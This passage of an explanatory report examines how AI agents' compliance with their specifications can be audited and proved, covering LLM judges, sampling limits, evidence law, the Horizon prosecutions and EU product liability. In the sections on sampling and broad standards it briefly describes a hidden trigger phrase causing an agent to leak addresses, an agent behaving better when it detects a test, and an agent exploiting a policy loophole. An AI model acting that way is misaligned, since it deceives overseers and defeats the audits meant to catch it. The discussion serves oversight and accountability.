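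| The supplier's total liability cannot exceed the fees paid | The retailer recovers at most £6,000 |
| The contract gives no right to logs or help with an investigation | The retailer may be unable to find out why the agent paid |

There is a reasonable case for such terms. The supplier does not know whether a customer will use its agent for £20 refunds or £20,000 ones, and the customer chooses the agent's permissions. A supplier that had to cover every loss would also charge more, and some customers would rather pay less and supervise the agent themselves. Some of IMDA's members similarly thought that model developers should guard against general risks and that companies deploying agents should deal with the risks of their particular use.

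However, the supplier has much more influence over how the agent behaves within those permissions, and its customer usually cannot inspect the model. A small retailer has little power to negotiate. IMDA's group feared that if every company in the chain passed the risk on, consumers would end up with most of it. Some laws, including Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act, limit how far companies can disclaim liability. Priya is not a party to the contract between the retailer and its supplier, so she generally cannot enforce any protection in it.

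*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), from the European technology policy think tank Interface, proposes moving liability towards developers as agents become more autonomous. At the lowest two of its five levels of autonomy, the user supervises closely and remains largely responsible. Responsibility begins to shift at levels three and four, and at level five the developer bears more of it because the user has little control. The proposal is modelled on British self-driving vehicle law, which moves responsibility away from the person on board when the car drives itself.

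A developer does not set an agent's autonomy alone, as IMDA's group noted. If the retailer stopped requiring a manager's approval for large refunds, its agent would become more autonomous, and a scheme based only on the level of autonomy could reward the retailer for supervising less. A fairer contract would divide the loss according to who controlled the limit that failed. The supplier would pay if it had agreed to block refunds over £200 and its software let one through, but the retailer would pay if it had set the limit at £2,000 by mistake.

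## Can an auditor decide when the rule is vague or violations are rare?

Suppose the retailer and its insurer agree on which rules were in force in March, and have a complete and accurate record of the refund agent's actions that month. A program can then check every refund against the £200 limit in seconds. But the specification also includes the rule "disclose no identifying information about customers", and Zhao lists a similar rule among those that an auditor cannot check from records alone. Someone has to decide what the rule means and read the agent's messages, and there may be too many to read them all.

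### One email, two verdicts

On 18 March, the agent emails the maker of a back brace about a return: "The customer, who is head teacher of the primary school in Little Marling, found that it rubbed her surgical scar." An auditor could read the rule in two ways:

| Meaning of "identifying information" | What the email contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Names, addresses, phone numbers and account numbers | None of these | The agent kept the rule |
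| Anything from which the recipient could work out who the customer is | A job that only one person in the village has | The agent broke the rule |

Both readings are reasonable. The narrow one is easy to apply, even for a program. The wide one better fits the rule's likely purpose, since the manufacturer could find the head teacher's name on the school's website. The two sides agree on what the email says, so a more detailed log would not settle their disagreement.

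Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem with the data for *CatchBench*, a set of tests for methods of auditing agents. They removed free-text descriptions because some authors had included contact details, then scanned the rest for seven patterns, such as email addresses and phone numbers, and found no matches. They warn that this does not rule out indirect identifiers. They also deliberately kept references to the public sources, which a reader could follow to the original material. The release might therefore fail on the wide reading of the rule, although it passes on the narrow one.

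Language models used as judges have similar trouble. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) reports that leading models disagreed substantially about whether an agent had leaked something, because the answer depends on context and social norms. Every pair of models agreed more often when given people's judgments of other replies to the same prompt. Before deployment, the retailer could attach a dozen example cases to its rule, each with a verdict, including one about a customer whose job identifies her.

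### Refund policies with several right answers

Amazon's returns policy requires some items to be in "unused condition", which leaves open whether a customer may try on a coat or switch on a kettle. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) took 40 return requests that each depended on an ambiguous clause in this policy and paired each one with ten simulated customers. Four models handled all 400 combinations. Each case could end in one of seven ways, including a full refund, a replacement or a refusal.

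All four models reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of cases. Part of the disagreement was random, since two runs of the same model agreed between 28.6% and 69.5% of the time, depending on the model. But two people who marked the plausible outcomes for ten of the requests also disagreed substantially.

An auditor who checks only whether each decision was defensible could therefore approve both a refund and a refusal on identical claims. This inconsistency might also favour some customers. Simulated customers with outgoing or anxious personalities did slightly better than agreeable ones, although the correlations were tiny (0.11 or less). When Borkakoty and colleagues gave the agent a fixed rule for each ambiguity, its score for following the policy rose by 0.26 on a five-point scale.

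### How closely do models follow their makers' documents?

The longest public specifications come from AI laboratories and include OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and security, employees write most of the text, with some outside consultation. It is unclear whether these documents are promises. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* presents the document as a formal framework for how its models behave, but OpenAI's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes it as a "north star" that the company is still working towards.

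Researchers have tested models against these texts in several ways. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used 20 prompts for each statement in documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and had each company's own model judge the answers. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) used dilemmas that force a choice between two values, such as following instructions and giving sound business advice. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* put models through long conversations designed to make them break the rules.

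| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues | Models followed the text in 82% of answers for Anthropic, 76% for OpenAI and 64% for Google |
| Zhang and colleagues, 1,000 random dilemmas | At least one of five OpenAI models failed in 24% of dilemmas, and all five failed in 1% |
| *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* | Violations fell from 15.0% (Claude Sonnet 4) to 2.0% (Sonnet 4.6), and from 11.7% (GPT-4o) to 3.6% (GPT-5.2) |

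Newer models did better in the last of these tests, but the rates are not comparable across tests because the prompts and counting methods differed. Google's low score is also partly due to the document chosen, a set of 23 rules from 2022 for an earlier research chatbot called Sparrow. Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers should report how closely their models follow their specifications and how they ensure it. An insurer that relied on such a report would need to know how the developer chose the prompts and who judged the answers.

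Some failures come from the wording of the specification. Zhang and colleagues found that the Model Spec's instruction to "assume best intentions" often conflicts with its safety restrictions. If a user asks for information that could serve research or cause harm, a model may break one principle by answering and the other by refusing. The Model Spec can also be too vague to separate good answers from poor ones. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused. Some suggested safer ways to protect oneself and others offered no alternative, but the judges passed all of them.

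The judges often disagreed. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each read the full Model Spec and assessed the same 5,000 answers. Claude flagged 48% as violations or unclear, while the other two flagged about 36%. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science course without evolution or climate change. o3 passed the course because it contained nothing false, but Claude failed it because leaving out well-established theories made it less accurate. Zhang and colleagues checked such cases and attributed most of the disagreements to different interpretations of the spec, not to mistakes.

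The rule for combining verdicts therefore matters a good deal. In the dilemmas where OpenAI's models differed most, all five models failed 9.7% of the time if two of the three judges had to object to an answer, and 49.4% of the time if one objection was enough. The parties need to set this rule in advance too.

### Do automated judges agree with people?

Simple agreement rates can be misleading when violations are rare. Suppose two judges each pass 95% of the agent's messages at random, without reading them. They will agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of messages. Researchers therefore often report *Cohen's kappa*, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

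κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two random judges score 0, and judges who always agree score 1.

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), automated labels matched one person's labels on 72 of 105 responses (68.6%), with a kappa of 0.56. The labels described how a model handled a request, for example by refusing it, and assigning them is a slightly different task from finding violations.

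People may agree with one another even less. Borkakoty and colleagues had pairs of experts score the same refund conversations from 1 to 5 on measures such as how well the agent followed the policy. The two experts gave the same score only 23% of the time, and most of their kappas showed agreement no better than chance, although their scores were within one point of each other 72% of the time. After calibration on a few examples, the automated judge came within one point of the experts' agreed scores 84% of the time.

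*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that disagreements between models and people are concentrated in texts that also divide people, so a disagreement does not necessarily mean that the model is wrong. An auditor could run several models as judges and send the messages on which they disagree to a person. If people disagree as well, the right verdict is "undecidable", for the same reason as when a record is missing.

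Agreement does not prove that judges are right, either, because they may all follow a rule's wording but miss its purpose. The Model Spec tells models to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice and acknowledge their lack of expertise. In one emergency, the judges in Ahmed and colleagues' study made this mistake when they marked models as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR, which could have saved a life.

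### How a pooled score can hide a weak detector

A supplier might offer the insurer an automated auditor with a single impressive score. One of the tests in CatchBench shows why the insurer should ask for more. It covers 1,187 agent configurations from six sources, and a detector has to find the permissions that each agent does not need. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of flagged permissions that really are unnecessary) with recall (the share of unnecessary permissions that the detector flags):

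F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A useless detector that flags every permission has perfect recall. Its precision is 0.43, because 43% of all the permissions are unnecessary, so its F1 is 0.86/1.43, or 0.60. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 0.695 overall, which looks like a modest improvement. The results by source are very different:

| Source of configurations | Language model | Flag everything |
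|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | 0.990 | 0.750 |
| Synthetic | 0.972 | 0.763 |
| MCP | 0.744 | 0.654 |
| CrewAI | 0.518 | 0.388 |
| SWE-agent | 0.467 | 0.574 |
| n8n | 0.362 | 0.154 |

On SWE-agent's configurations, the model did worse than flagging everything. A retailer whose agent resembled those from n8n, a tool for automating office work, could expect detection far below the model's overall score.

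Even the near-perfect score is doubtful. InjecAgent's configurations always list the necessary tool first, so a rule that uses only this order, keeping the first tool and flagging the rest, finds all 510 unnecessary permissions and makes no mistakes. For three other sources, language models decided which permissions were unnecessary, so the score there partly measures agreement between models.

Models newer than Llama 3.3 also struggle with parts of an audit. Zhao and colleagues gave models the records of 126 failed agent runs and asked which step had caused each failure. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 picked the same step as people did in only 45% to 50% of runs.

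### No violations in 3,000 messages

Suppose the refund agent sends 60,000 messages a year. Reading them all for identifying information would take 5,000 hours, at five minutes each. The auditor instead picks 3,000 at random, spends 250 hours reading them and finds no violation.

Let p be the share of all messages that break the rule. The chance that n randomly chosen messages contain no violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest violation rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean sample, the auditor sets this chance to 5%:

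(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 3,000 messages,

p ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.001

so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that at most about one message in 1,000 breaks the rule. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 5% of such samples would be clean.

A violation rate of one in 1,000 would still mean 60 violations a year. The sample can therefore show, with the stated confidence, that at least 99.9% of messages complied, but not that all of them did. A single violation in the sample would raise the upper limit on the violation rate to about 4.7/n, or one message in 630.

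The calculation also assumes that the reader notices every violation in the sample. If an automated judge catches only 70% of them, finding none gives an upper limit on the violation rate of 3/(0.7 × 3,000), or about one in 700. If the judge also wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages, a person has to check about 60 false alarms.

A large sample can contain much less information than its size suggests. CatchBench's 660 customer-service runs come from four models attempting the same 165 tasks. Zhao and colleagues treated each task's four runs as a group, because counting them as independent would have made the results look more precise than they were. A large sample can also contain little information about a small group. If only 30 of the auditor's 3,000 messages are in Welsh, the upper limit on the violation rate for Welsh-speaking customers is about 10%.

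The limit applies only to the messages the auditor sampled from. If the supplier updates the model in January, last year's messages are weak evidence of this year's violation rate. Results from chosen test prompts don't carry over to ordinary use either. OpenAI warns that error rates on the deliberately difficult prompts it used to test GPT-5.4 Thinking do not represent average live traffic.

Selective misbehaviour is harder to deal with. Suppose the agent reveals a customer's address whenever a message contains a certain phrase, which normally appears once in 20,000 messages. The chance that a sample of 3,000 misses it is (1 − 1/20,000)³⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. The 3/n limit is still correct for last year's messages, but the violation rate could rise above it once a fraudster learns the phrase and uses it in every chat.

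An agent might also behave better when it can recognise a test, perhaps from an invented customer name or a dummy card number. The auditor would then learn little about how it behaves with real customers, even if it passed thousands of tests. She can avoid this problem by sampling real messages after they have been sent, provided nobody could predict which ones she would choose.

### Detailed rules or broad standards?

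An agent can also do harm without breaking any rule. Suppose a customer tells the refund agent that a £35 kettle gave her an electric shock. The agent checks the order, pays the refund, confirms it and discloses nothing about her. But no rule requires it to report the fault, so it doesn't, and the retailer sells another 400 kettles. A more capable agent may also find gaps in the rules that their writers missed. Borkakoty and colleagues cite a simulated airline booking in which Claude Opus 4.5 used a loophole to reach a result that the policy technically allowed but its writers had not intended.

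A broad standard, such as "handle each complaint as a careful employee would", would cover the kettle. Britain uses such a standard, the "careful and competent" driver. *Model Integrity and Character*, an essay on AI alignment, argues that AI systems will need good character more than obedience when they meet situations their rulebooks didn't anticipate. It contrasts the long list of rules in OpenAI's Model Spec with Anthropic's 84-page constitution, which mostly describes the character Claude should have. *Thoughts on Claude’s Constitution*, a commentary from OpenAI's side, compares the constitution to a letter of advice. Detailed rules can also penalise good conduct, as they did with the CPR instructions.

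Detailed rules help people know in advance what the agent will do and check afterwards whether it did. They also make it easier to treat like cases alike, which did not happen under the returns policy. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) objected that Anthropic's earlier constitution left the model to balance competing principles, so the intended behaviour was unclear when values conflicted. Anthropic has since replaced that text, but the objection applies to any document that relies mainly on judgement.

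Another drawback of a broad standard is that someone has to turn it into exact tests before an audit can use it. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* divided Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable statements. Another team might have divided it differently and found a different violation rate. If the retailer's insurer wrote such tests after a loss, it would regain much of the freedom to decide what counts as a violation, which a specification fixed in advance should remove.

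The retailer would do best with exact rules for payments and personal data, where a single mistake can do serious harm and a program can do much of the checking. It could add a broad standard for everything else, as long as it decides in advance who will apply it and what happens if they disagree. For example, it could name three experienced complaint handlers and treat any split between them as undecidable. All three would probably fault the agent for not reporting the kettle, but they might well split over the email about the head teacher.

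## What counts as proof in court?

A judge has to decide questions that an auditor could leave as undecidable. Suppose the retailer sues the refund agent's supplier over a £240 refund, and the records don't show whether the agent or a clerk paid it. In a 2008 English case, Lord Hoffmann described the law as "a binary system in which the only values are 0 and 1". The court must find either that the agent paid the money or that it didn't, and rules of proof determine which.

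### Burden, standard, authentication and hearsay

The *burden of proof* determines who loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. It normally falls on whoever brings the claim. The *standard of proof* is how sure the court has to be. In a civil case, the claimant must show that its version is more likely than not to be true. If the retailer shows a 60% chance that the agent made the payment, the court treats it as a fact that the agent did so, but at 50% the retailer loses. In a criminal case, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

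*Authentication* means showing that a record is what the party offering it claims. For example, a party might show that a file is the harness's log for 14 March and not something a person typed later, but the log could still contain errors.

*Hearsay* is a statement made outside court that a party offers to prove that what it says is true. Courts distrust it because nobody can cross-examine the speaker. The US Federal Rules of Evidence define a statement as a person's assertion, so American courts have mostly held that a time or amount recorded by a machine without human input is not hearsay. If a clerk adds a note to the machine's log, such as "customer says coat arrived torn", the note is hearsay, although an exception for regular business records may let it in. A judge can refuse that exception if the record looks untrustworthy. This check does not apply to the machine's own entries, so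 an opponent has to challenge their authenticity or reliability instead.

English civil courts admit hearsay and decide how much weight to give it. Criminal courts are stricter. If a machine's output depends on information a person supplied, they require whoever relies on the output to prove that the information was accurate.

The American hearsay rule may not apply to a sentence written by a language model, such as "I checked the order date", because no person asserted it. Yet it is the kind of untested statement that the rule was meant to keep out.

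### What an American certificate must contain

Federal Rule 901 sets a low bar for authentication. The party offering a record needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the record is what the party claims. For machine output, Rule 901(b)(9) lets the party describe the system and show that it produces an accurate result. This used to require a witness in most cases. Since December 2017, two parts of Rule 902 have allowed a written certificate instead:

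| Rule | What it covers | What the certificate must show |
|---|---|---|
| 902(13) | A record that an electronic system generated | The system produces an accurate result |
| 902(14) | Data copied from a device or file | A process of digital identification, usually a comparison of hashes, shows that the copy matches the original |

A qualified person has to sign the certificate under penalty of perjury, or the foreign equivalent, and include the facts that they would have given as a witness. For the refund log, an engineer might certify that:

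- she has run the retailer's agent software since 2024
- the harness writes an entry, with the time and amount, whenever the agent calls the payment tool
- staff compared March's entries with the payment company's list and found no differences
- the attached file contains every entry for 14 March, and its hash matches that of the stored log.

The first three statements are for Rule 902(13), and the last is for Rule 902(14). Before trial, the retailer must give its opponent written notice and a fair chance to inspect the log and certificate.

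The third statement matters most because, without it, the engineer would be vouching for the retailer's own software, and the hash would show only that the retailer had accurately copied what the harness wrote. The certificate establishes only that the log is authentic, so the supplier can still argue that it is inaccurate or incomplete.

Rule 901(b)(9) itself blurs this distinction by making accuracy part of the test for authenticity. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, discusses the criticism that the rule conflates the two. It also cites a warning, in an October 2025 memo to the federal rules committee, that abolishing the rule could make simple machine records harder to authenticate.

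### Rule 707 is still a proposal

In federal cases, Rule 702 requires expert testimony to help the court, rest on enough facts, and come from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. A party might avoid this test by offering a program's conclusion without an expert. Proposed Rule 707, which the Capital Area Bar Association quotes in full, would close this gap by applying the same test to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, if the evidence would have to pass that test when given by a witness. The proposal exempts "simple scientific instruments".

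The rule would probably not cover an entry of "£240 paid at 15:31", because a witness could report the payment without being an expert. But it would cover a program's finding that the agent's email about the head teacher "probably" identified her, so the retailer would have to show that the program reached such findings reliably.

The Justice Department thought that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the proposed rule addressed a speculative future need, while trial lawyers at the American Association for Justice found the proposal too broad, as Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (Williams, 2026) reports. Other critics feared that it would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without an expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that courts can already admit such evidence. According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary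 Rules Face Decisive Votes*, she suggested limiting the rule to "computer-generated conclusions". Her wording would make it clearer that an ordinary payment log is exempt.

As of December 2026, Rule 707 is not law. The rules committee's *Meeting Agenda* (2026) for May records two hearings and more than 70 written comments. In June, the body above the committee sent the proposal back for revision and further study. The committee planned a small conference on it for the autumn, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Later in the year, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's work on AI rules.

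### The English presumption and the Horizon prosecutions

In England and Wales, criminal courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) summarises the rule as "the computer is always right" unless shown otherwise. If a defendant shows that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution must prove that it was working.

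Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer's statement to show that the computer was operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the statement. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal, and the presumption that computers work properly later replaced the requirement. The Post Office had argued for the change, according to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*.

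The Post Office was then introducing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, for the subpostmasters who ran its local branches. Suppose Horizon showed a branch should hold £30,000, but the subpostmaster could find only £22,000. The Post Office, which brought many of the prosecutions itself, could offer the £8,000 shortfall as evidence of theft or false accounting. The court presumed that Horizon was working. To rebut the presumption, the subpostmaster needed evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the fault records. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* argues that people without access to the system are unlikely to be able to get such evidence.

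In 2019, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. Two years later, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It found that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon, and had in effect tried to reverse the burden of proof.

According to Mayer Brown (2025), more than 900 subpostmasters were reportedly convicted between 1999 and 2015. The Solicitors Journal gives a figure of over 700, which is close to the usual count of cases the Post Office prosecuted itself. In May 2024, Parliament took the rare step of quashing convictions by statute.

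The presumption explains only part of the disaster. The Post Office also failed in its existing duty as a prosecutor to disclose material that might help the defence. Section 69 might not have saved every defendant, because a prosecutor could have called a witness to vouch for the system. A Fujitsu engineer gave evidence in support of Horizon at a trial in 2010. But it would at least have made the prosecution raise the question of reliability in every case, even when the defendant had no expert.

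Presuming that a computer "worked" raises a further problem for AI agents. A harness can run exactly as its programmers wrote it and still leave an action out of its log, as SWE-agent did when it dropped tool calls. Courts should therefore not use the presumption to infer that a log is complete.

### What has come of the 2025 review

The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption between January and April 2025. It wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or a fraud detector's findings, and to exclude what a device merely captures, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. The refund agent's log would contain both kinds, because it would include a customer's message as well as the agent's finding that her order qualifies for a refund, which is software output.

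Probable Futures, a research project on AI in law enforcement, told the ministry that prosecutors and software developers should have to prove that a system is reliable. It also wanted prosecutors to acknowledge that errors in technology that works with probabilities are important evidence for the defence.

Members of the House of Lords tried to change the law sooner. In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69, as Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records. In March, she proposed a milder version, under which computer evidence would be admissible if nobody challenged it, nobody reasonably could, or the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew both amendments.

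Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the March debate that the minister seemed determined to deal with the problem through court rules instead, according to Parallel Parliament. He cited the minister's letter, which said that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that German systems must pass formal tests. He pointed out that criminal courts in both countries had continued to function. Parallel Parliament also records Baroness Kidron asking how a person harmed by a computer error could make their case without proper access to the system. Changing the burden of proof would help such a defendant, but they might still need the fault records to answer the prosecution's expert.

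On 1 May 2026, the committee that writes the criminal courts' rules approved draft changes for ministers to discuss with those peers. The changes are meant to make lawyers comply with existing hearsay law, including the duty to prove the accuracy of information that people put into a computer. The committee's minutes, *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026), also warn of "potentially severe consequences" if every case required proof that a computer was working correctly. That concern is fair, because a speeding case, a bank statement and a murder trial may all involve computer output.

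The changes did not appear in *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which took effect on 5 October. By September, the government had not published a response to its call for evidence. The presumption therefore remains. The review also does not cover civil cases, where a dispute over the refund agent would normally end up.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union has gone further in helping injured people obtain evidence. Its new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A manufacturer must pay for damage caused by a defective product even if it took every care. The directive counts software as a product, including AI that a customer uses over the internet.

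It covers only certain kinds of harm to individuals, mainly injury, damage to private property, and loss of data they do not use for work. Someone could claim if an AI agent wiped their family photographs. The retailer could not claim for its £240 loss, because it is a company and the loss is purely financial.

Suppose the motorway car from the earlier example goes on sale in 2027 and hits a lorry stopped in fog. The lorry driver is hurt and sues the manufacturer. She first has to present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, perhaps a police report and photographs of the road. The court must then order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. This could include the car's design domain, the recorder's entries and reports of similar crashes. The court can protect trade secrets and require the manufacturer to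 present technical data in a form she can understand.

She still has the burden of proving the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive lets her rely on several presumptions:

| If this is established | The court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer failed to disclose relevant evidence as ordered | The car was defective |
| The car broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm | The car was defective |
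| An obvious malfunction in ordinary conditions caused the damage | The car was defective |
| The car was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both |

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. Even if it withholds the recorder data and the court presumes a defect, it might use traffic camera footage to show that the lorry pulled out too late for any car to stop.

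The duty to disclose covers evidence at the defendant's disposal, so the first presumption does not clearly apply if the car never wrote a log or only the car's owner holds it. The lorry driver could instead rely on the last presumption, or argue that the lack of a recorder breached a mandatory safety requirement. The manufacturer would reply that a recorder helps investigate crashes but does not prevent them. Courts will have to settle how the directive treats data that a company deleted on schedule before anyone complained.

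The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive with a similar presumption for claims based on carelessness, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. The retailer would therefore have to rely on national law to recover its financial loss.

### Does keeping to the specification defeat a claim?

Compliance with a specification is usually good evidence for the defence, but it rarely decides the case. A claimant can usually rely on a violation as good evidence, but still has to connect it to a legal duty and a loss.

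| Claim | If the system kept to its specification | If the system broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The operator may have been careless in writing the specification | Evidence of carelessness, but the operator may have set a stricter limit than the law requires |
| Product defect | The product may still be less safe than people are entitled to expect | Often strong evidence of a defect |
| Contract | Defeats a claim based only on the specification | Establishes a breach if the specification is part of the contract |

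In negligence, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care. Even following industry practice may not be enough. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeal court held the owners of two tugs responsible for barges lost in a storm. Most tugs had no reliable radio, but one would have let the crews hear the weather forecast and take shelter. A refund agent's operator has a weaker defence than those owners, because it followed a rule that it wrote itself.

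American courts often accept a breach of a company's own rules as evidence of negligence, but they do not treat those rules as the legal standard. If they did, a retailer that cautiously set a £100 limit would be easier to sue than one that set no limit. Official rules carry more weight. In Britain, either side in a civil case can rely on a breach of the Highway Code, but the breach does not by itself establish fault.

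Under the EU directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A car that always keeps the 12.5-metre gap its maker specified may still be defective if that gap is too short. The maker has a defence if legal requirements caused the defect, but its own specification is not a legal requirement.

American law comes closest to making a breach of the specification decisive. Under a widely used test, a product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was. A brake pad thinner than the drawings require clearly qualifies. Software is harder to classify because every copy may contain the same fault. If every car follows too closely in rain, the fault looks more like bad design, and the claimant may have to show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer.

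The specification matters most in contract law, because a supplier that promises a £200 limit breaks its promise when the agent pays £240, even if the supplier took care. But the contract may contain other promises. In *MT Højgaard v E.ON* (2017), a contractor designed the foundations of an offshore wind farm to an international standard. The standard contained an error that greatly overstated the strength of the foundations, and they began to fail soon afterwards. The UK Supreme Court held the contractor liable because the contract also required a design that would last 20 years. A supplier whose agent follows every written rule could also be liable if the supplier promised that the agent would prevent fraudulent refunds.

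### Did the violation cause the loss?

A claimant normally has to show that the loss would not have happened without the breach. In the case of the £240 refund, the result depends on what would have happened if the agent had obeyed the £200 limit:

| What the agent would have done | Loss caused by the breach |
|---|---|
| Passed the request to a manager, who would have refused it | £240 |
| Paid £200 and stopped | £40 |
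| Passed the request to a manager, who would have approved it | Nothing |

The log records only what happened, so it cannot show which of these would have happened. The retailer might produce managers' decisions on similar requests. If the managers approved 70% of those requests, the supplier has a good argument that the breach cost the retailer nothing.

A violation may be only weak evidence of causation, as a braking calculation shows. Suppose the motorway car was travelling at 112 km/h, just above the 110 km/h limit of its design domain. With a one-second reaction time and braking at 6 m/s², it needs v + v²/12 metres to stop, where v is its speed in metres per second. That is about 108 metres at 110 km/h and 112 metres at 112 km/h.

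If the car detects a stationary lorry 110 metres ahead, it can stop in time at the permitted speed, but at 112 km/h it hits the lorry at about 17 km/h. The violation therefore caused the crash. If the car detects the lorry only 60 metres ahead, it hits it at about 90 km/h, compared with 87 km/h at the permitted speed, so the same violation accounts for very little of the damage. To tell the two cases apart, the court needs the detection distance, and so depends again on the log.

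### What follows from a missing log?

English courts have long held missing evidence against the person who made it unavailable. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The judge told the jury to assume the stones were the finest that would fit the setting, unless the goldsmith produced them.

The principle can also apply to records that were never made. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), a shipping company had failed in its duty to measure noise on its ships, so there were no measurements to support a claim for a crew member's deafness. The Court of Appeal held that a defendant whose breach of duty makes a claim hard to prove in this way risks adverse findings. An operator that fails to keep logs despite a legal or contractual duty to do so could face the same treatment. The retailer has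 no such duty under the EU's AI Act, so a customer would need to find one in another law or a contract.

American federal courts are more cautious about lost electronic data. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, they first ask whether the party that lost the data should have preserved it for current or expected litigation, whether that party failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and whether another source can replace the data. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. But the judge can tell a jury to presume that the data was unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of it, so careless deletion is not enough. The rule does not cover logs that the operator never kept.

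There are two separate reasons for counting a missing log against an operator. One is that its absence may be evidence, because an operator with something to hide has more reason to lose its records. How strong that evidence is depends on how often operators lose logs innocently. Suppose, before anyone looks for the log, there is a 30% chance that the agent broke its rule. Honest failures destroy 3% of all logs, and operators hide another 9% when there has been a violation. The log is then four times as likely to be missing after a violation, and its absence raises the odds of one to

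(0.30 / 0.70) × (0.12 / 0.03) = 1.71

or a probability of about 63%, enough to satisfy the civil standard. If operators hide only 1% of the logs of violations, the probability is about 36%, and the claimant still loses. Nobody knows the true figures for AI agents. Innocent losses may be common, as Jing's tests of a badly designed log suggest.

The other reason, that an operator should not gain by losing its log, applies even if operators rarely cheat. The operator chooses what to log and can usually keep the records cheaply, while an injured person can do neither. The Horizon cases show the danger of letting one party control the evidence while the other has the burden of challenging it.

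The objections have some merit. A strict rule would be hard on small firms that depend on a supplier's logs. It would also push operators to keep customers' conversations for years, which would reduce privacy, and would encourage claims in which the missing log had little to do with the loss. It might lead to more logs but not better ones, because an operator can satisfy a simple duty to keep a record with one that omits the awkward parts.

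A court can meet most of these objections by limiting the inference to what the missing record would have shown. If the retailer deleted the order date after a customer complained, the court can reasonably infer that the date supported her claim to a refund. The deletion is not evidence that the agent also disclosed her address. The inference should be weaker if a disk failure destroyed a whole week of records, and stronger if only her order is missing.

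## What have disputes over self-driving vehicles shown?

Three American disputes over automated cars show how far declared limits and vehicle records can settle such arguments. One concerns Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road and stays responsible. The other two concern driverless cars that Cruise and Waymo ran in California, with no human driver who could share the blame.

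### Benavides v. Tesla

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The road ended at a junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light, and the car went straight through at about 62 mph (100 km/h). It hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

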